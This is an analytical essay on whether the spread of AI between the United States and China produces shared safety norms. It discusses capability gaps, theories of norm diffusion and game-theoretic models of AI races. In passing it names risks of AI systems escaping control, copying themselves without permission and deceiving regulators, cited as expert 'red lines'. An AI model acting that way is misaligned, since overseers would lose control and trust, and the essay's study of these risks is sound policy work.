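# Does the spread of AI between rival states produce shared safety norms?

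## What does the claim say, and how could it be tested?

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence, and each sees it as part of their rivalry. But the technology still passes between them, because researchers publish papers, firms sell chips and subscriptions, and many developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Diffusion is the spread of AI models, chips, tools or research from one state to others, by sale, publication, copying or independent catching up.

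The dangers spread too. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and a model that knows enough biology may help someone make a pathogen. Developers and governments try to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control through safety practices, such as testing a model before release. The question is how the spread of AI between rival states affects those practices.

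One answer is that the spread of AI draws rival states together. States that hold the same technology face the same dangers, learn similar lessons and end up following common rules. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes something like that outcome. In its account, the major powers share four worries (cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that escape control) and are settling on the same remedy, tests before release.

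The opposite answer is that diffusion makes both sides less careful, because a state with a rival close behind loses a month of its lead for every month it delays out of caution. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, made a version of this argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, and that if they slow by more, Chinese projects will pull ahead. A third possibility is that diffusion has little effect either way and states set their safety rules for other reasons.

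### Capability, access and technique

The claim means different things depending on what spreads. A state has a dangerous capability when its developers can build a model that has it, or when they hold the parameters of such a model. Nobody abroad can then attach conditions to the model's use. Shared norms might still develop if officials come to fear the capability once their own state has it. But a state can acquire the capability without adopting the safety practices needed to control it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that monitoring, filters and user bans all require control over access. A developer who publishes a model's parameters gives up that control permanently. The title of The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.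 On safety, it didn’t* (2026) makes a similar complaint, but it overstates how closely open-weight models match the frontier on capability.

Access is permission or the practical ability to use a model, chip or research result that someone else controls. The controller can set terms, watch for misuse and withdraw the service, so it could spread a safety rule by making it a condition of use. The rule would hold as long as the user had no alternative. But the user would be following the supplier's rule, and may well drop it once it has its own model.

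A state can adopt a rival's safety techniques, such as a method for testing a model or for training it to refuse harmful requests, without obtaining the rival's model. For these techniques the claim is close to true by definition, since a state that adopts its rival's test has adopted its rival's practice. It is less certain whether the state will keep using the test and what else it will learn from it. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, concedes that testing for a dangerous capability is sometimes close to working out how to build it. He would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability, and thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

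### How far capability had spread by late 2026

Capability is the easiest of the three to measure. Analysts often express the gap as a lag, the number of months since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best one today. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates this lag from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. On that index, every frontier model (the most capable of its time) since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the lag ranging from four to fourteen months.

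In May 2026 Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones instead. The two comparisons overlap because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese and closed, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is American and open. From January to May the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times on resampled data, and counted an open model as matching an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open model must have the higher central estimate, the lag is six months.

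Epoch gives two reasons why even that estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too small. Open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public tests, and the leading developers of closed models do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

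For cyberattack skills alone, AISI reported in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese firm Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks. On simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI warned that the result might not apply to other fields, and that open models might not repeat the jump that two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

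Later tests support the warning. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's own cyber index. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models on offensive tasks. The lags that AISI and Epoch found show that the gap had not closed, but they do not prove that it widened over the summer, because the two organizations measure it differently.

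Reports of near parity use a different measure, the gap in test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cited a 2.7 per cent gap from Stanford's annual AI Index. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. When the leading models all score highly, a small difference in scores can represent many months of work.

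Other tests show wider gaps between models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of that gap came from a recent change in the index's method. The article also cited estimates that the lag might grow to nine months, from between three and six, as Washington tightened its rules on renting chips abroad and American firms made distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder. Rankings are even less stable. Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

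Together, the figures suggest that Chinese developers were roughly half a year behind, perhaps more, which is about their average lag since 2023. The pessimistic answer may depend more on how large people believe the gap is than on its measured size. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make the United States comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer.

### What would count as a shared norm

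Convergence means that two states or their developers come to follow similar safety practices, for whatever reason. The shared practices can be stricter or laxer than before, so two rivals that both stop testing their models have also converged. Knill (2005), introducing political scientists' research on the subject, asks whether national policies converge on strict or lax regulation.

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, citing Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security* (1996). The Carnegie Endowment (2017) gives the now standard wording, "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity", and complains that policy debates often apply the word to things that are not norms. A norm differs from a habit because it involves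 a sense of "ought". Two firms may run the same test because it is cheap, but if running it is a norm, a firm that drops the test meets disapproval.

Disapproval and excuses can both be evidence of a norm. In the 1990s the United States kept using land mines in South Korea but took trouble to explain why it had to. Finnemore and Sikkink treat this explanation as evidence that the United States recognised an emerging norm against mines, since otherwise it would have had nothing to justify. They separate the existence of a norm from the behaviour it is supposed to influence, to avoid circular reasoning. A stricter standard makes sense for AI safety, because a rule protects no one if states acknowledge it but don't follow it. By this standard, a norm is shared when each side follows a practice, expects the other to follow it, and treats it as a breach if the other stops.

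Five tests, in rising order of difficulty, lead up to it:

1. The same words: both sides name the danger in similar terms.
2. The same written policy: laws, standards or company policies on both sides prescribe the practice.
3. The same behaviour: developers on both sides carry it out, and outsiders can check that they do.
4. Behaviour kept when it is costly: they carry on when the practice delays a release, loses customers or gives the rival an opening.
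5. Mutual expectation: each side counts on the other to do it, and objects when the other does not.

A practice is a shared norm only if it passes all five tests. States need not pass them in order. The American position on mines, for example, nearly passes the fifth test but fails the third. Silence is hard to interpret on the fifth test, because a norm so deeply rooted that nobody thinks of breaking it also provokes no reaction.

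### Four explanations for convergence

Even if two rivals pass one of these tests, the cause still has to be established. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, distinguish five causes: imposition, international harmonisation, regulatory competition, communication across borders, and independent solutions to the same problem. For rival states and AI, four explanations cover most of the possibilities.

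| Explanation | What happened | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | The practice came across with the technology, or because of it | The practice follows the arrival of a model, chip or method; the later text repeats odd details of the earlier one; similar states without the technology lack the practice |
| Common shock | Both sides reacted to the same event | Both move soon after the event, whatever technology each of them holds |
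| Domestic reasons | Each side dealt with a problem of its own | The practice predates contact, takes a local form, and continues whatever the rival does |
| Bargain | Each side gave something in return | Official texts tie one side's steps to the other's; each side stops if the other does |

Counting the countries that share a rule can't show why they share it. Countries watch one another, so ten governments with the same rule don't count as ten independent discoveries. Comparative political scientists call this Galton's problem (Braun and Gilardi 2006). The causes can also change over time. In *The international sources of policy convergence*, Busch and Jörgens (2005) traced the spread of six environmental policies and thought it likely that different mechanisms had mattered at different times. In AI, a shock might start a practice, diffusion might supply the method, and a bargain might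 later make the practice last.

The details of the rules are more useful for testing the claim than the number of rules. The GCSP article describes the new rules as emerging independently in Washington, Beijing, Brussels, Seoul and Abu Dhabi, which, if true, would suggest that states adopted them for domestic reasons. Yet it also reports that South Korea's decree, a framework from the Chinese standards committee TC260 and an American draft bill all set the threshold for the most powerful systems at or near 10²⁶ operations of training computation. Regulators most likely took that number from one another's texts, since nothing about the dangers themselves implies it.

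The cause of similar cyber testing in rival states is harder to identify. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. It focuses on cybersecurity and came two months after the jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Beijing tightened its own cyber tests around the same time, that jump alone could explain both changes.

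Sheehan expects governments to adopt AI safety measures mainly for domestic reasons. He describes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. He warns against a bargain in which China offers more safety in exchange for looser American controls on chips, arguing that a half-hearted concession will not solve a hard technical problem. If he is right about the motives, Washington and Beijing could pass the first four tests even if diffusion had no effect.

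### Testing for help with biological weapons

Both sets of distinctions apply to testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. This practice easily passes the first test because, according to the GCSP article, almost no government disputes the danger. The result on the second is more mixed. The Shanghai AI Lab, working with the safety organisation Concordia, wrote a framework that requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release, and TC260's standards also favour such tests. But a laboratory's framework binds at most that laboratory, and the American order of June is voluntary and mainly concerns cyberattacks.

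The third test requires results for particular models, with enough detail about the method for an outsider to judge them, which a policy document alone cannot provide. Evidence for the fourth would be a developer holding back a release, or leaving biological data out of training, while its rival did neither. Sheehan gives reason to doubt that the fifth is met. He supports the official dialogue that the two countries agreed to set up in 2026 partly because leaders who know nothing of the other side's tests will assume the worst. A government cannot hold its rival to a practice that it cannot see. Evidence for the fifth would include a protest from Beijing over an untested American model, or a public excuse from the developer.

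The cause would remain uncertain even then. A government can fear an engineered pandemic without a rival's example, so domestic reasons could explain much of this practice. They may not explain the methods as well, because technical research on frontier safety is more established in the United States than in China. If Chinese biological tests reused American question sets or pass marks, diffusion would explain the form of the practice, though not the decision to adopt it.

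## By what routes could safety rules travel with a technology?

A Chinese laboratory might adopt an American biological test by any of five routes. Its scientists might meet the test's designers at a conference, or become alarmed by their own model. A foreign customer might ask for the results, or a chip supplier might make testing a condition of sale. The laboratory might also want to look responsible. Political scientists have a theory for each route, mostly developed by studying nuclear weapons, trade and the environment. Only the second route, in which scientists are alarmed by their own model, strictly requires the dangerous capability itself to spread.

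### Learning among experts

Governments that face a new technical problem often don't know where their interests lie, so they ask people who seem to understand it. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, calls a group of such people an epistemic community if its members share four things: values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Belonging to the same profession is not enough. Economists share methods and training, but only a narrower school, such as the Keynesians, also shares a policy project. By the same reasoning, AI engineers are a profession, but those who think models could escape control and want governments to require tests for it may be an epistemic community. Haas expects members of an epistemic community, unlike lobbyists, to withdraw from the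 debate if evidence undermines their beliefs about causes.

The process starts with uncertainty, often after a shock. Experts explain what caused the problem and what each response would probably do, which can change what leaders think their country needs. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their views outlast the crisis. Their ideas cross borders through conferences, journals and joint research, or when leaders they have persuaded influence leaders in other states.

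Nuclear arms control is the standard example. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) argues that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the ideas and practices that the two superpowers came to share. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had no experience to guide them and relied on these experts' theories and abstract models. Fears that an AI system might escape control also rest more on theory and experiment than on any catastrophe, which may give experts a similar opportunity to influence leaders. Maas's *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019) draws on this history to argue that organised experts can help bring about arms control for military AI.

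Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, found that the two governments learned to different degrees in five areas: the destructive power of nuclear weapons, how to control them, their spread to other states, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of deterrent forces. He distinguishes simple learning, in which a government finds better means to the same end, from complex learning, in which it reconsiders the end. In AI, testing models more carefully because failures embarrass a country's companies would be simple learning. A government would show complex learning if it concluded that an accident in a rival's laboratory was its problem too. A shared norm probably requires some complex learning.

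This route can work between rivals only if experts on both sides are free to meet and speak frankly, and if their leaders trust them enough to listen afterwards. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series of meetings at which American and Chinese AI scientists agreed on two statements. The second, issued in Beijing, set "red lines" that included AI systems copying themselves without permission and deceiving regulators.

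If this route works, such phrases should appear first in the experts' statements, then in papers by officials who know the experts, and only later in rules. Governments that listened to experts should also act sooner than similar governments that didn't. Contributors to Haas's special issue looked for this pattern by comparing policymakers over time and across countries with and without active expert groups.

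Experts may still have little influence on the decisions that matter most. Haas accepts that they shape the form of a policy, while the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow it. In the same special issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists behind the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, and his case suggests that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict. Frontier AI is a subject of intense political conflict. Leaders can also consult experts to justify decisions already made, and blame them if things go wrong. The evidence is also thin. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research since 1992 has kept to groups of scientists and single case studies. Single cases can show that experts sometimes matter, but not how often governments ignore them.

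### Exposure to the danger

Rival states may end up with similar precautions, even without goodwill towards each other, because they own similar dangerous systems. Such a system can hurt the state that owns it. Its engineers see near misses, its officials worry about theft or unauthorised use, and its leaders start to want locks, tests and clear lines of command for their own protection.

During the Cold War this motive operated alongside competition. *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (Nye, 2011) describes the superpowers as playing two games at once, one in which both gained from avoiding nuclear war and a political one in which one side's gain was the other's loss. Exposure gives a state reasons to be careful in the first game only if warnings are visible, the people who see them can tell their leaders, and the leaders believe they can act on them without giving up too much.

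Latecomers have an advantage. *Michael Krepon's Op-ed in Arms Control Wonk on Nuclear Learning* points out that states which acquired the bomb later could study existing practices and then follow, reject or adapt them, although every nuclear state also learned by doing. The leader can also learn by watching its rival, without the rival's experts having to explain anything. Nye's 1987 article cites a Pentagon official's account that, after seeing the Soviet Union base its new SS-24 missiles on trains kept in garrisons, the US Air Force decided that this arrangement might be safe enough.

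If exposure matters, safety practices should tighten after a state acquires a capability, and states without it should move later or not at all. Each state should also deal first with the dangers that threaten itself. A government might guard its own systems against loss of control long before it worried about foreigners misusing an open-weight model published by its companies. Sheehan reports that China's first AI rules concentrated on how AI creates and spreads information online, to keep the technology from disrupting the state's existing information controls. Washington does not see such disruption as a danger, so exposure made China stricter without bringing it closer to its rival.

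The main objection is that people who own the same weapon can draw opposite lessons from it. In 1965 the Soviet general Talenskii, whom Nye quotes in his 1987 article, wrote that no illusion was more dangerous than the idea that thermonuclear war could still serve politics. Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin, who served in the same army and knew the same weapons, warned that ruling out victory in advance would lead to "moral disarmament". Which view prevailed depended on argument and politics inside the Soviet Union, not on possession alone. Owning a powerful system may also lead a state to hurry.

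Lessons can also come too late. Nye thinks the superpowers took decades to adapt to nuclear weapons. Strategists concluded in 1946 that an arsenal large enough to survive an attack and retaliate would be sufficient, but the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile soon cast doubt on that view. AI developers replace their best models every few months. AI failures may also be harder to detect. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but Nye notes that hostile code inside a power grid may go unnoticed for a long time. If most AI failures are similarly hidden, a state could own a dangerous model for years without feeling any more or less safe.

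### Selling into a regulated market

Companies often adopt foreign rules because they want foreign customers. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), because California's strict limits on car exhaust spread well beyond the state. A carmaker that wanted to sell there had to build cleaner cars. Once it had paid for the engineering, it had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere, and might support them because they burdened competitors that had not yet adapted. German carmakers that already met American standards favoured stricter European ones for this reason.

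Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, describes a similar process for the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She lists five conditions: a large market, a government able to regulate it, a willingness to set strict rules, a target of those rules that cannot simply move elsewhere, and a product that is expensive to make in separate versions. If all five hold, a company follows the European rule everywhere because one version is cheaper than two. The company's home government does not have to act, though it may later copy the rule into its own law.

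How well this works for AI depends mostly on the last condition. A developer can easily add or remove a filter for each country, so a rule about filters may stay within the market that imposed it. The results of testing what the underlying model can do are harder to confine to one market. If a test for the European market shows that a model can help design a pathogen, the developer knows that the same model can do so elsewhere, although it may still decide to sell it there unchanged. Siegmann and Anderljung, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), expected parts of the EU's AI law to influence companies abroad, especially large American firms whose systems the law would class as high-risk.

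If American developers cannot sell a model in China, Chinese testing requirements give them no commercial reason to change it, and the same is true of Chinese developers and American requirements. But developers from both countries might still adopt the same European, Korean or Gulf rule because they compete for the same customers there.

If companies adopt a safety practice because a foreign market requires it, exporters would probably adopt it before companies that sell only at home, and would probably lobby their own governments to impose it on everyone. A developer that left the market could drop the practice. This route is a weak source of shared norms because the company is obeying a third party, and neither Washington nor Beijing has come to expect anything of the other. Commercial pressure is even weaker on a developer that gives its model away and earns little from the regulated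 market.

### Conditional access

A supplier can also demand safety directly, in return for something the recipient wants. The United States tried this with civilian nuclear technology under its 1950s Atoms for Peace programme. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987*, Nye explains that Washington hoped exporting the technology would give it leverage to keep recipients' use of it peaceful. An AI supplier might offer chips, computing time or a frontier model in exchange for security measures or test results.

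A simple calculation shows when the recipient has a reason to comply. Let *c* be what the rule costs it, *p* the probability that the supplier detects a breach, and *L* what the recipient would lose if the supplier cut it off, after allowing for the best substitute. Complying pays if

*c* < *p* × *L*.

Suppose obeying a safety rule costs a buyer 10 and losing access to the supplier's chips would cost it 40. The supplier then needs to catch more than a quarter of breaches to make obeying the cheaper choice. If a domestic chip reduces the loss from 40 to 8, even perfect detection won't deter breaches, because losing access costs less than obeying.

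The calculation assumes that the supplier would cut the recipient off, which may be expensive for a company that depends on the revenue. The threat also depends on whether the supplier can withdraw what it has provided. A supplier can stop a cloud service immediately, but a chip keeps working after delivery unless the buyer needs spare parts or updates, and nobody can recall published model weights. Recipients would therefore probably accept the strictest conditions before delivery or under a continuing service, and cooperate less as substitutes improve. The rule itself should be easy to find, since it would be written into a contract, a licence or an agreement between governments.

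A promise of access can also fail between rivals because the recipient must believe that it will keep the goods if it behaves. Siddiqui and colleagues write that the United States began its semiconductor controls in 2020 and that the Biden administration expanded them four times. If Chinese officials think Washington wants to keep China behind however carefully China tests its models, they will see nothing to gain from good conduct. Sheehan opposes trading chips for safety and says American negotiators should walk away if the Chinese side wants only chips. His warning about half-hearted concessions applies more strongly to promises of research and care, which are hard to measure, than to conditions an inspector can check, such as guards and locks at a data centre.

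### Imitation for standing

States sometimes adopt a rule because respectable states have it. Finnemore and Sikkink describe the life of a norm in three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments that a practice is wrong, often through an existing organisation such as the United Nations. The states that join at this stage mostly have domestic reasons. If enough states join, the norm reaches a tipping point and the second stage, a cascade, begins. Other states then follow under international pressure, even if nobody at home is asking for it, because they want to seem legitimate, to conform, or to be well thought of. In the last stage, internalisation, officials and professionals take the rule for granted and stop arguing about it.

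Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. It also matters which states adopt it, because a norm can't achieve its purpose without certain states. For frontier AI, those are the United States and China. If a hundred governments that train no frontier models promised to test them, the danger would hardly change.

Concern for reputation seems to have affected nuclear policy. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Nye quotes, thought that American officials may have been cautious about using the bomb more because of moral and public-relations concerns than because they feared escalation. Rivals may care little about each other's opinion, but they often want the approval of the same third countries. States may also adopt a norm early because they want to lead, as some did in the campaigns against land mines and cluster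 munitions. This route can work for AI only if both rivals value the opinion of an audience that rewards caution and can tell real caution from pretence.

If states adopt a safety rule for the sake of their standing, many should do so within a short period, including some that have no use for it, and their texts should be similar. Their conduct may not change. Siddiqui and colleagues offer the closest look at the texts. They collected 44 Chinese and American policy and company documents in April 2024, coded them line by line in the original languages, and judged the overlap between the two countries to be at least moderate on every major category of risk except privacy. They left out international declarations to see what each country told its own public, so the overlap is less likely to be diplomatic politeness.

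The overlap is still only in wording, and the measure of it is rough. The sample had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and the researchers settled coding disagreements by discussion, without formally measuring how often coders agreed. A government that adopts safety language for one audience can also drop it when it prefers another. President Biden's executive order on AI supplied much of the American evidence, but the Trump administration rescinded it after the researchers had finished their analysis. Vice President Vance then declared that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

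Critics also object that the theory makes norms too easy to find. The reading notes *Finnemore and Sikkink* call the two scholars' reasoning about slavery circular, because the scholars say slavery needed a widespread belief that it was appropriate, but their evidence for that belief is that slavery existed.

### What has to spread

The routes depend on different kinds of diffusion, and they respond differently when the follower builds an equivalent system of its own.

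| Route | What must pass between states | Effect of the follower having its own equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning among experts | Ideas, usually through personal contact | Experts have more experience to compare, but perhaps more secrets to keep |
| Exposure | The capability itself, by transfer or independent catching up | The route begins |
| Market access | Products sold where the rule applies | The follower has more to export, and so more reason to meet foreign rules |
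| Conditional access | A good or service the supplier can withhold | The supplier's leverage shrinks or disappears |
| Imitation for standing | Information about what other states do | Little direct effect |

Two governments could share their safety tests while one restricts chip sales to the other. Sheehan recommends something close to this.

The spread of capability gives the follower a reason to fear accidents, but it also ends other countries' ability to attach safety conditions to the technology. Once the follower has good substitutes for foreign chips and models, any precautions have to come from its own fear of accidents, which may take years to develop if the nuclear case is a guide. Until then, it may have a dangerous system with neither foreign conditions nor domestic fear to prompt precautions.

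## When does a rival's catching up make both sides less careful?

A follower that builds its own dangerous system also pressures the leader, which has less time for precautions. The pessimistic view of diffusion is that both sides then cut corners. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have examined this reasoning with simple mathematical games, in which each side chooses how careful to be, expecting the other to act in its own interest. The pessimistic view holds in only some of these games, depending on how much each side minds losing, how much caution slows it down and how much it fears a disaster.

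### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the best-known game, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, for example, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster, which harms every team equally.

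Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's hostility ("enmity" in the paper), which measures how much the team minds the other side winning. A team with a hostility of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with a hostility of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.4 and hostility is 0.8. If the leader chooses safety of 0.5, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety below 0.1, because it has to make up a gap of 0.4. Winning that way gives it about a 10 per cent chance of success, which is worth 0.1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.2, which is also worth 0.1. The follower therefore gains nothing by gambling. If the leader were any more careful, gambling would pay. For a lead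 *D* and hostility *e*, the leader's safety is

*D* / *e*

as long as *D* is smaller than *e*. With a larger lead, the leader can afford complete precautions.

Diffusion narrows the lead. If the follower closes half the gap, cutting the lead to 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Hostility would have to fall to 0.4 to bring safety back to 0.5. In this game, diffusion makes the race safer only if it reduces hostility by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. The argument that chip controls give the leader time to be careful by preserving its lead depends on the same relationship between lead and safety.

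Armstrong and colleagues think sharing technologies or discoveries could reduce hostility by building trust between nations, but they don't estimate by how much. The effect probably depends on how the technology spreads. A leader that chooses to share a discovery may win some goodwill, but neither side is likely to become friendlier if the follower catches up by distilling the leader's models without permission.

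Both teams in the paper are equally hostile, but only the follower's hostility matters in the calculation above. The leader expects to win, so its dislike of losing doesn't affect its choice. By the same reasoning, American developers can be more cautious if Beijing is less afraid of an American victory. Washington can influence that fear somewhat by saying and showing what it would do with a lead.

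### More teams and more information

Diffusion also brings more teams into the race and lets each team learn more about the others. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the overall probability of disaster when each team's capability is random. The table shows the results of their formulas if hostility is 1 and every capability between 0 and 2 is equally likely.

| What each team knows | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
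|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. Information about the teams' capabilities is also dangerous, because it can show a team that a rival is so close that cutting corners on safety could decide the race. Without that information, a team can't tell whether taking that risk would help.

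Both results have exceptions. If hostility is low and cutting corners greatly increases speed, a race can be safer when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when capabilities are private and matter much more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

The highest score always wins in that game. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, the probability of winning depends on a quantity they call decisiveness. A state that performs 0.2 better than its rival wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88 per cent when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small gain from cutting corners is more likely to bring victory.

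How much luck matters also changes the effect of information. Rivals that can see each other's capabilities may cut corners if they find they are close, or compete less if they find they are far apart. In the main numerical example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness exceeds about 6. Publishing test scores could therefore reduce the danger early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and increase it later.

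Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with Cold War races. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials could not check this claim, believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed publicly that the two countries were close in space technology, and President Eisenhower responded by giving the delayed American satellite programme a higher priority.

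These cases support the claim that beliefs about a rival can speed up a race. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a state can build more missiles or launch a satellite sooner without dropping a precaution. The article's account of the atomic bomb is more relevant to safety. Edward Teller feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and he and his colleagues remained worried until after the first test, even though they had calculated that this was improbable. The US government went ahead partly because it did not know how far Germany's programme had got.

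### When the follower is more dangerous behind than level

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a less pessimistic conclusion about catching up in their preliminary working paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, each state can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster, which both states consider worse than losing. Waiting can be worthwhile because a state that learns enough can eventually use the technology without danger. The follower may also catch up with the leader or overtake it.

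If hostility is moderate, or the follower's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, the follower waits. Catching up then raises the risk, as it does in the 2013 game. If hostility is high and the follower's technology is fairly good, it gambles with a system it doesn't understand, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. The leader may then take more risks too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. Once the follower has caught up, it can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better, so the risk falls.

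The paper compares this to a running race, where runners are most tempted to cheat when they are too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cheating. Runners further back give up, and those who are level don't need to cheat.

Chinese developers, who are roughly half a year behind with highly capable systems, could fit that description. Whether they do depends on how bad Chinese leaders think losing would be, which nobody has measured. Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that outsiders should help a follower catch up. They would rather reduce hostility, because in their game greater hostility never lowers the chance of disaster and often raises it.

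Sharing might also work as an incentive for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. But if the prize for winning is large, the pact prevents a race only when the gap between them is of certain sizes. Like other forms of conditional access, it also becomes less effective as the follower finds substitutes for what the leader shares.

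### Safer techniques and greater risks

Even sharing safety techniques can backfire. People sometimes respond to better protection by behaving less carefully, which is called risk compensation. A state might likewise hold back a powerful AI system it considers too dangerous, then deploy it once it has been made only partly safer.

Stafford and colleagues give a numerical example with fairly low hostility, at 0.3. When each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 per cent chance of disaster, both states can be willing to hold it back. Below about 17 per cent, they use it at every stage of the race. Cutting the danger of each use from 21 to 16 per cent therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely. Further cuts reduce the total risk, because the states already use the system at every stage and can't become less cautious.

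In this game, high hostility strengthens the case for sharing safety techniques. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using their most dangerous systems already, so a safety technique changes their behaviour less and prevents more accidents. Friendlier rivals may be holding those systems back, and a modest safety improvement could tempt them to start using them. The paper suggests delaying the release of some safety research until it can reduce the danger substantially, or working on a less powerful system that states might use instead. Sheehan proposes deciding what to share by weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability, but this test also needs to account for changes in deployment. A technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer could still increase the total danger if it persuades a government to deploy the model where it had previously refused to.

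Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguishes openness about safety techniques and goals, which he thinks is plausibly beneficial, from openness about code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities. The second kind brings more developers close to the front. Suppose a leader needs six months to install a control mechanism after finishing the rest of its system. With a year's lead, it can do this and stay ahead. If competitors are only weeks behind, it must give up the lead or skip the work. A close race forces the same choice if a safe system runs a hundred times more slowly than an unsafe one. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

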